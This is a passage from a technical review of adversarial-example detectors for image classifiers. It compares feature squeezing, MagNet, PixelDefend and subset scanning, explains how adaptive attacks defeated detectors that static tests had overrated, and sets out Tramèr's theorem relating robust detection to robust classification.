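| 0.25 | 0.969, lead 0.030 | 0.998, lead 0.002 | 0.446, lead 0.547 |
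| 0.30 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.503, lead 0.494 |

Subset scanning's lead over Defense-GAN on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST nearly disappears as the budget grows, partly because Defense-GAN squares each difference. A change of 0.01 at every pixel has a mean square of 0.0001, which the generator's ordinary copying errors can easily hide. At 0.25, the mean square is 0.0625, or 625 times as large. On CIFAR-10, Defense-GAN did no better than chance at any budget, probably because its generator couldn't reproduce even clean photographs well.

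The largest leads are the hardest to interpret. For example, reversing Defense-GAN's scores would have raised its lowest AUC from 0.234 to 0.766. The AUC from subset scanning also depends on which layer is scanned. On MNIST at a budget of 0.01, scanning the fifth convolutional layer gave an AUC of 0.228, slightly below Defense-GAN's.

Cintas and colleagues compared a subset scan of the autoencoder's reconstruction errors with two other methods, the mean reconstruction error and a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data. The FGSM and BIM attacks had a perturbation budget of 0.01.

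| Dataset and attack | Subset scan | Mean error | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, BIM | 0.698 | 0.641 | 0.478 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | 0.672 | 0.630 | 0.497 |
| Fashion-MNIST, DeepFool | 0.599 | 0.477 | 0.534 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HopSkipJump | 0.956 | 0.935 | 0.546 |
| MNIST, BIM | 0.998 | 0.751 | 0.624 |
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.983 | 0.725 | 0.624 |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 0.992 | 0.574 | 0.637 |
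| MNIST, HopSkipJump | 0.999 | 0.619 | 0.537 |

In the paper's autoencoder, scanning the reconstruction errors beat averaging them by 0.247 to 0.418 on MNIST, but by only 0.021 to 0.122 on Fashion-MNIST. This is the closest the paper comes to testing subset scanning against MagNet's reconstruction-error detector. Because the two papers used different autoencoders, the result doesn't show whether subset scanning beats MagNet.

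### Later benchmarks and baselines

A benchmark can avoid many of these mismatches by running every detector on the same attacked images. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* set up such a benchmark for eight detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The benchmark includes attacks in which the attacker has full, partial or no knowledge of the classifier, and its code is public so that others can add detectors. But it, too, runs MagNet without the reformer.

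A baseline's settings can also change between papers. *Provable Adversarial Detection*, from 2026, allowed feature squeezing a false positive rate of 20% instead of the original 5%. The higher rate lets the baseline catch more attacks but also causes many more false alarms, so readers can't directly compare the new detection rates with the original 84.53%.

Some recent papers discuss the older methods without running them. In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) detect adversarial examples on microcontrollers, the small chips inside many everyday devices, by measuring the chip's power consumption. Their detector correctly classified 318,360 of 318,400 clean and attacked inputs, with no false alarms. They compare its accuracy with that of four earlier detectors, including one built for network intrusion detection systems. They leave out MagNet and feature squeezing because, they say, both add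 too much computation for a small device.

### Computing cost

None of the four original papers timed all the methods on the same machine, but the work each one requires is fairly clear.

| Method | Before use | For each image |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Choose a threshold on clean images | One extra classifier run per squeezer: two on MNIST, three on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
| MagNet | Train autoencoders and choose thresholds | Autoencoder runs, plus at least one extra classifier run on CIFAR-10 |
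| PixelDefend | Train a PixelCNN | About 0.28 seconds to purify a CIFAR-10 image |
| Subset scanning | Train an autoencoder and store its activations on clean images | Run the autoencoder as far as the scanned layer, then rank and sort the activations |

Feature squeezing takes the least work to set up. Xu and colleagues point out that MagNet takes more because it requires training an autoencoder on the whole dataset first. The difference in running time is less clear, since running MagNet's tiny CIFAR-10 autoencoder may well take less time than rerunning a large classifier for each squeezer, as feature squeezing requires.

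PixelDefend is much slower because it purifies an image one value at a time. At the speed Song and colleagues report, purifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 46 minutes on one graphics card, even with a method that avoids repeated calculations. Detection alone is faster because the whole image is already known, so the PixelCNN can compute the probabilities of all 3,072 values at once.

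Paul and Zuzak's measurements can also be used to estimate how much time feature squeezing would add on a microcontroller. Their classifier takes about 0.96 milliseconds per input, and their detector adds roughly 1.65 milliseconds. Each squeezer requires one extra classifier run, so one would add about 0.96 milliseconds and two would add about 1.93, plus the time to squeeze the image. Feature squeezing could therefore be about as fast as their detector.

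Feature squeezing needs the classifier's probabilities, so it wouldn't work on a device that outputs only the final label. The power-based detector can work with the label alone, but it needs a way to measure the chip's power supply.

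## Why tests against standard attacks overstated detection

The best-known results for all four methods come from static attacks, which explains much of the gap between the original figures and later ones. PixelDefend's detector, for example, collapsed under Uesato and colleagues' adaptive attack. Some other faults in the original tests made the methods look better even against attackers who knew nothing about the defence.

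### Weak attacks, averages and small samples

Some of the attacks were too weak to test a defence well. MagNet scored 100% against FGSM on MNIST at L∞ budgets of 0.005 and 0.010, but these budgets were so small that the classifier already scored 96.8% and 91.1% without it.

PixelDefend's tests used BIM with ten steps at a budget of 8. This reduced the undefended ResNet's accuracy to 0%, but more steps might have produced mistakes that survived purification more often. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, warn that even 20 to 40 steps may be too few for an attack to converge (stop improving with more steps).

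Feature squeezing's overall detection rate depends heavily on the mix of attacks. On CIFAR-10, the joint detector averaged 99.4% on the six versions of CW and 37.9% on FGSM and BIM, so a different selection of attacks could have produced almost any overall rate between the two.

A real attacker can also try several attacks and keep whichever works. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each image by the attack that does best on it. For example, if one attack gets past a defence on images A and B, and another on images C and D, each succeeds on half of the four images, but an attacker who runs both succeeds on all four. With PixelDefend, the plain ResNet scored 46% against FGSM and 46% against BIM. Its accuracy against an attacker who tried both would also be 46% if it classified the same images correctly each time, and lower otherwise.

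How failed attacks are counted matters most when an attack is weak. Of every 1,000 MNIST images that Meng and Chen attacked with FGSM at 0.005, about 968 did not fool the classifier. MagNet's score includes them, while a detection rate for successful attacks would count only the other 32.

Some of the figures are imprecise because the samples were small. The joint detector's 20.8% detection rate for FGSM on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 10 of 48 images, so the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 34%. Feature squeezing detected all of the roughly 50 images tested for each of several CW attacks, but its true miss rate on those attacks could still be as high as about 6%.

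Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of squeezers and reported the one that worked best across all the attacks. They set the threshold without adversarial examples, but their choice of squeezers depended on them. A defender facing an unfamiliar attack would have no examples of it to guide that choice.

### Why the smallest sufficient change is easy to detect

CW and DeepFool search for the smallest change that will fool the classifier. This makes them good for measuring how close an image is to being misclassified, but another small change to the images they produce can undo the misclassification.

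Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, show this with a 3 × 3 averaging filter, which is similar to feature squeezing's median filter. Blurring corrected the labels of 80% of CW images made with the confidence parameter κ at its lowest setting, but only because the attack stopped as soon as it succeeded. When they raised κ until the images stayed misclassified after blurring, the changes had to be three times larger. When they instead treated the blur as the classifier's first layer and attacked the two together, the changes were no larger than for an undefended classifier.

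Attacks that don't stop early can give themselves away in another respect. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a detector from a 2019 paper, *The Odds are Odd*, which adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's logits change. If m(x) is the predicted class's lead over another class, and δ is the noise, the detector's score is in essence

$$m(x) - \mathbb{E}_\delta\left[m(x + \delta)\right]$$

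This is the average amount by which noise reduces the lead. Suppose four images give these results:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| CW, just past the boundary | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 |
| PGD, very confident mistake | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Adaptive attack | 12 | 11 | 1 |

The CW image scores high because noise restores the correct label. The PGD image keeps its wrong label but scores even higher, because the attack has pushed that label's lead over the others far beyond what clean images produce. An attacker can aim for a lead within the normal range, so catching both images doesn't show that a detector will catch other attacks.

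Tramèr and colleagues did this by choosing a clean image from another class and changing the attacked image until its logits matched. If z gives the logits and x_t is the clean image, the attack minimises

$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

The original paper claimed a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255. With one source of noise, the detector caught 17% of images from the logit-matching attack, and with ten it caught 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the attack's gradient over random noise, the detector caught none of the images and the classifier mislabelled all of them.

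Another detector rejected an image if noise changed the classifier's prediction too much, or if an attack needed too many steps to change the label. Tramèr and colleagues took an adversarial image that the classifier mislabeled with very high confidence and blended it with the original. They used binary search to find a blend that was classified confidently enough to withstand noise but was close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to change its label in a few steps. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the images.

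### Ten detectors against a stronger attack

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, not including the four methods covered here. They used the L2 CW attack in two ways, first without regard to the detector and then with an objective designed to evade it. Six of the ten detectors proved much weaker than their original results had suggested, even against the first version.

The table covers six of the detectors. The last column gives the average L2 distance of successful adversarial images, first without the defence and then with it.

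| Detector and dataset | FGSM and JSMA, static | CW, static | CW, adaptive: L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra output class for adversarial images, MNIST | Nearly 100% detected | 98.5% detected | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate detector network, MNIST | Nearly 100% detected | 98% detected | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Detector on the classifier's inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 99% detected | 81% detected, with 28% false positives | 0.169 → 0.227 |
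| Density of activations in the last hidden layer, MNIST | Not reported | Detected, no rate given | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Disagreement under dropout, MNIST | 96% detected | 75% detected | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Averaging filter, MNIST | FGSM examples removed | 80% corrected | No increase |

A detector can have a high detection rate against a strong static attack and still fail against an adaptive one. The two detectors at the top both caught at least 98% of images from the static CW attack on MNIST, but the adaptive attack succeeded every time with only slightly larger changes to the images. On CIFAR-10 they did badly even against the static attack, with a 40% false positive rate at a 70% detection rate.

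The density detector compares an image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images from the same class. On CIFAR-10, it failed even when the attacker made no effort to evade it, because it rated 80% of adversarial images as more normal than the originals.

The dropout detector was the most resistant of the ten. It switches off random parts of the network and checks whether predictions on the same image then disagree. Evading it on CIFAR-10 required changes about five times larger than usual, though a person still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner call it the only one they hadn't completely broken.

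One detector appeared to work on MNIST because of a peculiarity of the dataset. It used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a combination of common patterns, and adversarial images had unusual weights on the least important patterns. Carlini and Wagner traced this to pixels near the border, which are almost always black in clean digits but slightly brighter after an attack. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and they suggest that an attacker on MNIST could leave those pixels unchanged. Subset scanning's near-perfect MNIST results may have a similar cause.

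Hiding the detector's parameters didn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner trained one copy of a detector for the attacker and another for the defender, each on half the data. Images made to evade the attacker's copy of the extra-class detector also evaded the defender's copy 98% of the time, the same rate as when neither side had a detector. The changes were only 4% larger.

### Why a failed attack proves little

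A failed adaptive attack doesn't show that a defence is robust, because the attack may be badly designed. Carlini and Wagner first attacked a dropout-based detector by adding its uncertainty score to the objective of the CW attack, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. The score was based on probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single weight in the objective worked throughout the search. They then dropped the score and looked for images that fooled many random copies of the network at once. This attack succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector.

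Gradients can also be useless when a classifier's mistakes are easy to find. If a defender rounds the classifier's logits to a very fine grid, the gradient becomes zero, as it does when a squeezer rounds pixels. The rounding changes almost none of the labels, so almost all the same images still fool the classifier, but an attack that follows gradients can't find them.

The k-Winners-Take-All defence deliberately makes gradients misleading. It keeps the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A very small change to an image can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes in jumps rather than smoothly. The original paper claimed that, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the defence gave 13.1% accuracy under attack with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

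Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly disturbed copies of the image before each step of the attack. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The same type of network keeps more than 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so the added defence appeared to help but made the network much weaker.

Randomness in a defence can cause a similar problem. ME-Net discards random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. An attack that used one random draw per step left 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but averaging the gradient over 40 draws reduced this to 15%.

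Sometimes a detector looks stronger than it is because the attack code is wrong. The paper that proposed the detector with two checks reported success rates of 8.5% and more than 32% for PGD with two different losses at the same perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues thought this gap was unusually large and checked the code, which used the raw gradient instead of its sign. When the classifier is confident, that gradient can be 0.00001 or smaller, so the attack barely changed many of the images.

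PixelDefend's failed attack on its own purifier belongs with these cases, since an attack that avoided the vanishing gradients later succeeded.

### Attacking a classifier and detector together

The usual way to evade a detector is to combine two goals in one objective. The attacker wants the classifier to choose the target class t and the detector's score g to fall below zero, which here means that the detector accepts the image:

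$$\min_{x'} \; \mathcal{L}(f, x', t) + \lambda \, g(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon$$

The loss L falls as the output of the classifier f moves towards the target class, and λ sets how much weight the attack gives to evading the detector. If λ is too small, the image fools the classifier but the detector catches it. If λ is too large, the detector accepts the image but the classifier still labels it correctly. The best value may also change during the search.

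In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call the resulting problem "perturbation waste". Suppose an image already scores −5 on the detector, well below the zero needed to evade it, but the classifier still labels the image correctly. Lowering the detector's score further wastes part of the perturbation budget, but the attack can keep doing so because every reduction in g improves the combined objective.

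Tramèr and colleagues found that a careful evaluation had used an attack that wasted effort. The defence it tested trains a separate detector for each class and consults only the one for the class the classifier predicts. The original attack raised the detector scores for all the wrong classes, although it needed to raise only one. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked one wrong class, made the classifier predict it, and then raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. At a 5% false positive rate, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. For a second version of the defence, it fell from 55% to 37%, so a better attack doesn't always defeat a defence completely.

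The selective attack by Bryniarski and colleagues doesn't require choosing λ. Each step changes the image to fool the classifier if the classifier doesn't yet output the target class, and to fool the detector otherwise. The attack can still alternate between the two without succeeding, because a step that fools the classifier may make the image easier to detect, and the next step, in correcting that, may undo the misclassification.

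Their orthogonal attack removes the part of each step that affects the other goal. If a is the gradient for the current goal and b is the gradient for the other, it uses

$$a - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2} \, b$$

For a two-pixel image with a = (2, 1) and b = (−1, 1), the dot product of a and b is −1, so moving along a would slightly undo progress on the other goal. The formula gives (1.5, 1.5), whose dot product with b is zero. A small enough step in this direction still helps the current goal and hardly affects the other.

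Bryniarski and colleagues tested both attacks on four detectors that no one had yet broken. The table gives the better of the two results at an L∞ budget of 0.01. For the image-statistics detector, they ran only the orthogonal attack. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier chose a randomly assigned wrong class and the detector accepted the image.

| Detector | Success in the original paper | New attack, 5% false positives | New attack, 50% false positives |
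|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense layer analysis | At most 13% | 83% | 44.1% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | At most 9% | 93.1% | 76.6% |
| Image statistics (SPAM) | 3% | 98.8% | 54% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the new attack succeeded every time against all four detectors when they were set to a 5% false positive rate. Many attacks succeeded even at the 50% rate in the last column, a setting that would make a detector unusable because it rejects half of all clean images.

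The honeypot detector comes from *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, which used MagNet as a weaker baseline. The detector relies on weaknesses deliberately trained into the classifier so that attacks leave a recognisable pattern. Bryniarski and colleagues ran FGSM against it as a static test and measured an AUC of 0.994.

Two of the others use ideas similar to the baselines. The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier's predictions with those of a second network that sees a transformed image, much like feature squeezing. Dense layer analysis looks for unusual activations, as subset scanning does, but trains a network to recognise them. Its failure suggests that activations are no safer from an attacker than pixels, but doesn't prove that subset scanning would fail too.

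The SPAM result is less certain because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a small neural network instead of the original group of simple classifiers. For the other three detectors, they used code and models from the original teams.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even an accurate detection rate can give a false impression of how useful a detector would be. In Xu and colleagues' detection tests, about half of the images came from attacks, while a deployed system may receive very few. If π is the share of inputs that are successful attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

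$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi) f}$$

At feature squeezing's CIFAR-10 rates of 84.53% for detection and 4.93% for false positives, only 1.7% of alarms would be real if one input in 1,000 were an attack. The share changes quickly as attacks become more or less common:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 65.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 14.8% |
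| 1 in 1,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17% |

With a stricter threshold, the detector would miss many more attacks, and most alarms would still be false if attacks were rare. At the 1.28% false positive rate used in the comparison with MagNet, feature squeezing detected 61.88% of attacks. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, about 4.6% of alarms would be real.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.085%, or one clean image in 1,180, for half of the alarms to be correct at the original detection rate. The CIFAR-10 test had only about 550 clean images, too few to measure a rate that low.

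How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Asking a user to take another photograph is a minor inconvenience, even if most alarms are false. A false alarm is more serious if it leads the system to call a security guard or stop a car.

### What an adequate test requires

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is fully specified. If the defenders then change the defence, they need a new attack and can't just rerun the old one, just as a researcher who keeps adjusting a model to the same test data can't trust its score on that data.

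A detector must be tested with attacks designed to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time, within a stated norm and budget. Plotting the attack's success rate against the budget gives more information than a single figure and can reveal a broken attack. With an L∞ budget of 1, when pixel values range from 0 to 1, the attacker can replace the image with a clean photograph of something else. A detector with a 5% false positive rate should accept about 95% of such replacements, so an attack that succeeds much less often at that budget isn't working properly.

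Testers should also check whether more steps or new random starting points improve the attack. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence with one detector per class, doubling the steps to 200 and using ten random starts reduced its accuracy by only one more percentage point. This gave them some confidence that their attack was close to its limit.

An evaluation should include some attacks that work without gradients, by comparing the defence's scores or labels on slightly different images. Attacks transferred from another network are a poor substitute because, according to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of moderate robustness.

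A standard collection of attacks such as AutoAttack isn't enough to evaluate a defence. AutoAttack was tested on four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, and it only partly succeeded on two that they broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to many detectors. They argue that someone can always build a weak defence that stops a particular attack, so a defence's success against existing attacks is little evidence that it will survive a new one designed for it.

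Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to report the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, preferably with the full ROC curve, to test on more than MNIST, and to publish their code. They had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors in their study because the code was not public, even after they asked for it.

### The case for static tests

A static test is still useful because it measures protection against people who don't know about the defence. Someone who downloads a standard attack and runs it on a public classifier is a plausible threat. Static tests are also a quick first check, because a detector that can't catch an unaware attacker has little chance against an informed one.

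This protection still depends on the attack's settings. Stronger settings of existing attacks got past feature squeezing, and EAD, which used no knowledge of MagNet, got most images past it. A good static test would therefore try a wide range of budgets and confidence levels and report the worst result.

Even a low detection rate for failed attacks can help expose an attacker who is still searching for one that works. Suppose someone sends 100 failed attempts to an online service protected by feature squeezing. At its MNIST rates, the detector would raise about 20 alarms, compared with four for an ordinary user who sent 100 images. A single alarm isn't convincing evidence of an attack, but the operator could notice the unusually high number of alarms and block the account.

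This works best against attackers who have to experiment on the live system. An attacker with a copy of the classifier and detector can search in private and submit only the finished image. Others can spread their attempts over many accounts. An honest user with a poor camera might also trigger far more than four alarms.

Detection can also make an attack slower or force it to change the image more. The adaptive attack on feature squeezing takes about 20 seconds per MNIST image, which would slow down someone who needed millions of images but still allows 180 an hour on one computer. Bryniarski and colleagues' attacks took a few minutes on CIFAR-10 and a few hours on ImageNet, using a single graphics card. Larger changes are probably a more serious obstacle for the attacker where a person might see them, as with dropout on MNIST, where the changes were close to visible.

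### Whether testing has improved

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet when they attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, they reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below what its paper claimed. Nearly all of those papers had included an adaptive attack, but it was often borrowed from earlier work and poorly suited to the new defence.

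Some later detectors are trained against adaptive attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) treats training as a contest in which the attacker changes the image to evade the detector and the defender adjusts the detector to catch it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's 2026 detector, also trained against adaptive attacks, still missed most of the successful ones on CIFAR-10. Its detection rate is far below those from the static tests of 2017, but its test was much harder.

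*Provable Adversarial Detection* allowed feature squeezing a 20% false positive rate. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, a detector with that rate would raise about 200 false alarms for each attack it caught, even if it caught every attack.

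## What a robust detector would imply for classification

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be used to build a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, although that classifier might be far too slow to run. Detecting an altered image is therefore closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems, even though a detector can reject the image without working out what it shows. Readers can therefore check a detector's published results by comparing them with what the best robust classifiers achieve.

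### The theorem

Tramèr treats the classifier and its detector as one system, f_det, which gives each image either a label or the symbol ⊥, meaning "rejected". The system's risk R is the share of clean images it gets wrong, including any it rejects. Its robust risk with detection is

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f_{\text{det}}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f_{\text{det}}(x) \ne y \ \text{ or } \ f_{\text{det}}(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\right]$$

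The expression in brackets is 1 if the system gets the clean image x wrong or gives a wrong label to any altered image x̂ within distance ε of x, and 0 otherwise. An ordinary classifier can't reject anything, so its robust risk R_adv is the share of clean images that have a mislabelled image within distance ε, counting the clean image itself.

The theorem holds for any distance d that is a metric, including all the norms used in image attacks. Suppose a detector has risk α, and robust risk with detection β at distance ε. Then there is an explicit classifier f_clf with

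$$R(f_{\text{clf}}) \le \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad R^{\epsilon/2}_{\text{adv}}(f_{\text{clf}}) \le \beta$$

The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, output its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search every image within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and output that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, output a random label.

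### Why the search finds the right label

Suppose a detector is robust at ε = 8 on a clean photograph x of a horse, and an attacker changes x by at most 4 to produce x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, it must label x̂ "horse", because x̂ is within 8 of x.

If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within distance 4 of x̂. These include the original photograph x, which the detector accepts, because a detector that rejected x would not count as robust on that image. The search therefore always finds an accepted image.

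It might find another accepted image, x′, first. But x′ can't be far from the original:

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le 4 + 4 = 8$$

The detector gives no wrong labels within 8 of x, so it must label x′ "horse" too. The same holds for any other accepted image the search might find, so the new classifier is robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at ε.

The proof wouldn't work for an attacker who could change the image by 6. The classifier would have to search within 6 of x̂ to be sure of finding the original image x, so the search could include images up to 12 from x, where the detector may accept images with wrong labels.

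Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect one or two flipped digits, because the result is not a valid message. But it can correct only one. If 000 arrives as 011, the nearest valid message is 111, which is wrong.

The theorem also has a converse. A defender with a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can build a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. If ε is 8, an attacker can fool this detector only with an image within distance 8 of the original whose neighbours within distance 4 all get the same wrong label. But the midpoint between the two images is one of those neighbours, and a classifier robust at 4 labels it correctly. This detector rejects clean images near a decision boundary, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust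 accuracy.

### Two qualifications

The first qualification is the amount of computation the search requires. If the classifier searches a CIFAR-10 image with a radius of three steps on the 0-to-255 scale, each of the 3,072 values has up to seven options, so the number of candidates has about 2,600 digits. Following gradients would be faster but could miss the images the detector accepts. PixelDefend's purification is a similar but practical method, since it also looks for a better image near the input.

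Second, clean images that the detector rejects count as errors. Otherwise, a detector that rejected everything would have a perfect score. If a detector rejects 5% of clean images, the new classifier may fail on attacked versions of those images, because the search is no longer guaranteed to find the original. A high detection rate therefore implies little about classification unless the false positive rate is low.

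### MagNet's figure as a claim about classification

MagNet rejected or correctly classified 99.9% of CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM at an L∞ budget of 0.025, and had 86.8% accuracy on clean images. Meng and Chen claimed this result only for attackers unaware of MagNet. If the result had held against every attack at that budget, MagNet would have failed on at most 13.3% of images, 13.2% when clean and another 0.1% when attacked. The theorem would then give a classifier with at least 86.7% accuracy against attacks with a budget of 0.0125, or about 3.2/255.

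MagNet's worst-case accuracy can't be 99.9%, because in its tests it was right on only 96.0% of images attacked with BIM at 0.010, and an attacker with a budget of 0.025 could use those images too. If 96.0% were the worst case, the implied classifier would still have at least 82.8% accuracy.

Such a classifier would have been remarkable in 2017. Song and colleagues' ResNet with BIM adversarial training scored 32% that year, though at a larger perturbation budget of 8/255. Meng and Chen wrote that they did not know how to find robust classifiers "or even if they exist".

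By 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data scored 85% at 2/255 and 79% at 4/255 in Tramèr's tests. Linear interpolation gives about 81% at 3.2/255, still below the figure implied by MagNet's results. The gap is wider at 6.4/255. MagNet's 100% against FGSM at 0.050 would imply about 86.8% accuracy there, while the same classifier would score roughly 71%, judging by its results at 4/255 and 10/255.

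Recent results are mostly for a budget of 8/255. They come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack, or from papers that use the same kind of test:

- Codesota's *robustbench-cifar10-linf*, a partial copy of the results from April 2026, has a top score of 71.07%, for a network published in 2023. The record may be higher, because the copy lists only three networks.
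- *Auto-ART* (2026) lists one network with 66.10% robust and 88.74% clean accuracy, and another with 63.89% and 93.69%.
- *VanillaBench* (2026) covers robust models that score 27% to 64% under attack and 82% to 94% on clean images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the robust scores are 16% to 54%.

A network with 71% robust accuracy at 8/255 should score higher at 3.2/255, so current classifiers may be close to the robust accuracy that MagNet's 99.9% implied. But robust classification at 8/255 is far from solved. By the converse of the theorem, a classifier with 71% robust accuracy at 8/255 corresponds to a detector with 71% robust accuracy at 16/255. A paper that reported 90% for a detector at 16/255 would in effect be claiming a large advance in classification.

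### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Some papers didn't report the robust risk directly, so he bounded it by adding the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate. The sum can count the same image more than once, so the true robust risk may be even lower.

For 12 of the 14 detectors surveyed, the published results implied a more robust classifier than any then available. Feature squeezing was the only one of the four baselines in the survey. This kind of survey needs a false positive rate and a detection rate at the same threshold, so it can't include subset scanning, whose results are given only as an AUC.

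The table gives five examples. *The Odds are Odd* and a 2019 method by Jha and colleagues are the two detectors whose results did not imply a classifier better than existing ones. The other three examples are feature squeezing, a 2019 detector by Miller and colleagues, and a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues.

| Detector | Dataset | Detector's budget | Implied accuracy at half that budget | Best classifier at half that budget |
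|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2 of 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 of 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 of 4.0 | At least 56% | 10% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | L∞ of 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | L∞ of 2/255 | At least 30% | 55% |

Most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case. Some of the papers claimed less than that, as did MagNet. But Raghuram and colleagues used adaptive attacks. On MNIST, they reported good detection at an L2 budget of 8.9, much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can often submit a clean image of another digit, so their attack must have been far too weak.

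Passing the check is not good evidence that a detector works. *The Odds are Odd* passed, even though Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero. Several of the detectors that failed had also been broken by then, some by Carlini and Wagner in 2017. The check would have given reason to doubt them before anyone designed an attack.

Certified defences allow a cleaner comparison because their robustness figures are mathematically proven. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a separate certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice those perturbation sizes, the classifier had 33% and the detector 32%. The detector thus tolerated changes about twice as large for nearly the same accuracy, as the theorem would suggest. Tramèr had expected the theorem to be less informative here, since unlimited computing power could certify a classifier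 by checking every nearby image.

### Could a detector be fast when a robust classifier is not?

The theorem does not rule out an efficient detector for a task that has no efficient robust classifier. Tasks without such a classifier may exist. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) cites artificial tasks, based on cryptography, where learning a classifier with 99% robust accuracy is as hard as Learning Parity with Noise, which cryptographers believe has no efficient solution. Tramèr agrees that his theorem can't extend these results to detectors, because the classifier it produces is inefficient.

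He doubts that this explains the published results on photographs. People recognise slightly altered photographs without difficulty, so some efficient process must exist. Existing robust classifiers also seem to be limited more by data than by computing power. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones. The theorem's classifier needs no more training data than the detector and uses its extra computation only when it classifies an image. If it beat every existing classifier, it would show that a slow search can make up for a shortage of data, which nobody has yet found a way to do.

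This argument rests on experience rather than proof, so it gives reason to doubt a strong detection result, but only a successful attack can refute one.

### Attackers with limited knowledge or computing power

The theorem requires the detector to handle every image within distance ε, including images that no known attack would produce. A detector tested only on static attacks might wrongly accept many of these other images. The classifier could find one of them in its search and output its wrong label, even if the attacker didn't know about the detector. MagNet's claim covers attackers who are unaware of the detector, so it doesn't imply a robust classifier or conflict with the theorem.

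*Provable Adversarial Detection* reports 84% to 90% detection on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, against attackers who know the detector's design but not a secret string of bits. Here too, comparing the figures with those of robust classifiers wouldn't reveal whether they are too good to be true, because the detector relies on a secret. A better test is whether attackers can succeed without knowing the secret, as Carlini and Wagner did against MagNet without knowing its parameters.

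Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study attackers and defenders with limited computing power. They measure power by the size S of the circuit each side can run. For any classification task that a small enough circuit can learn, they prove that at least one of these exists:

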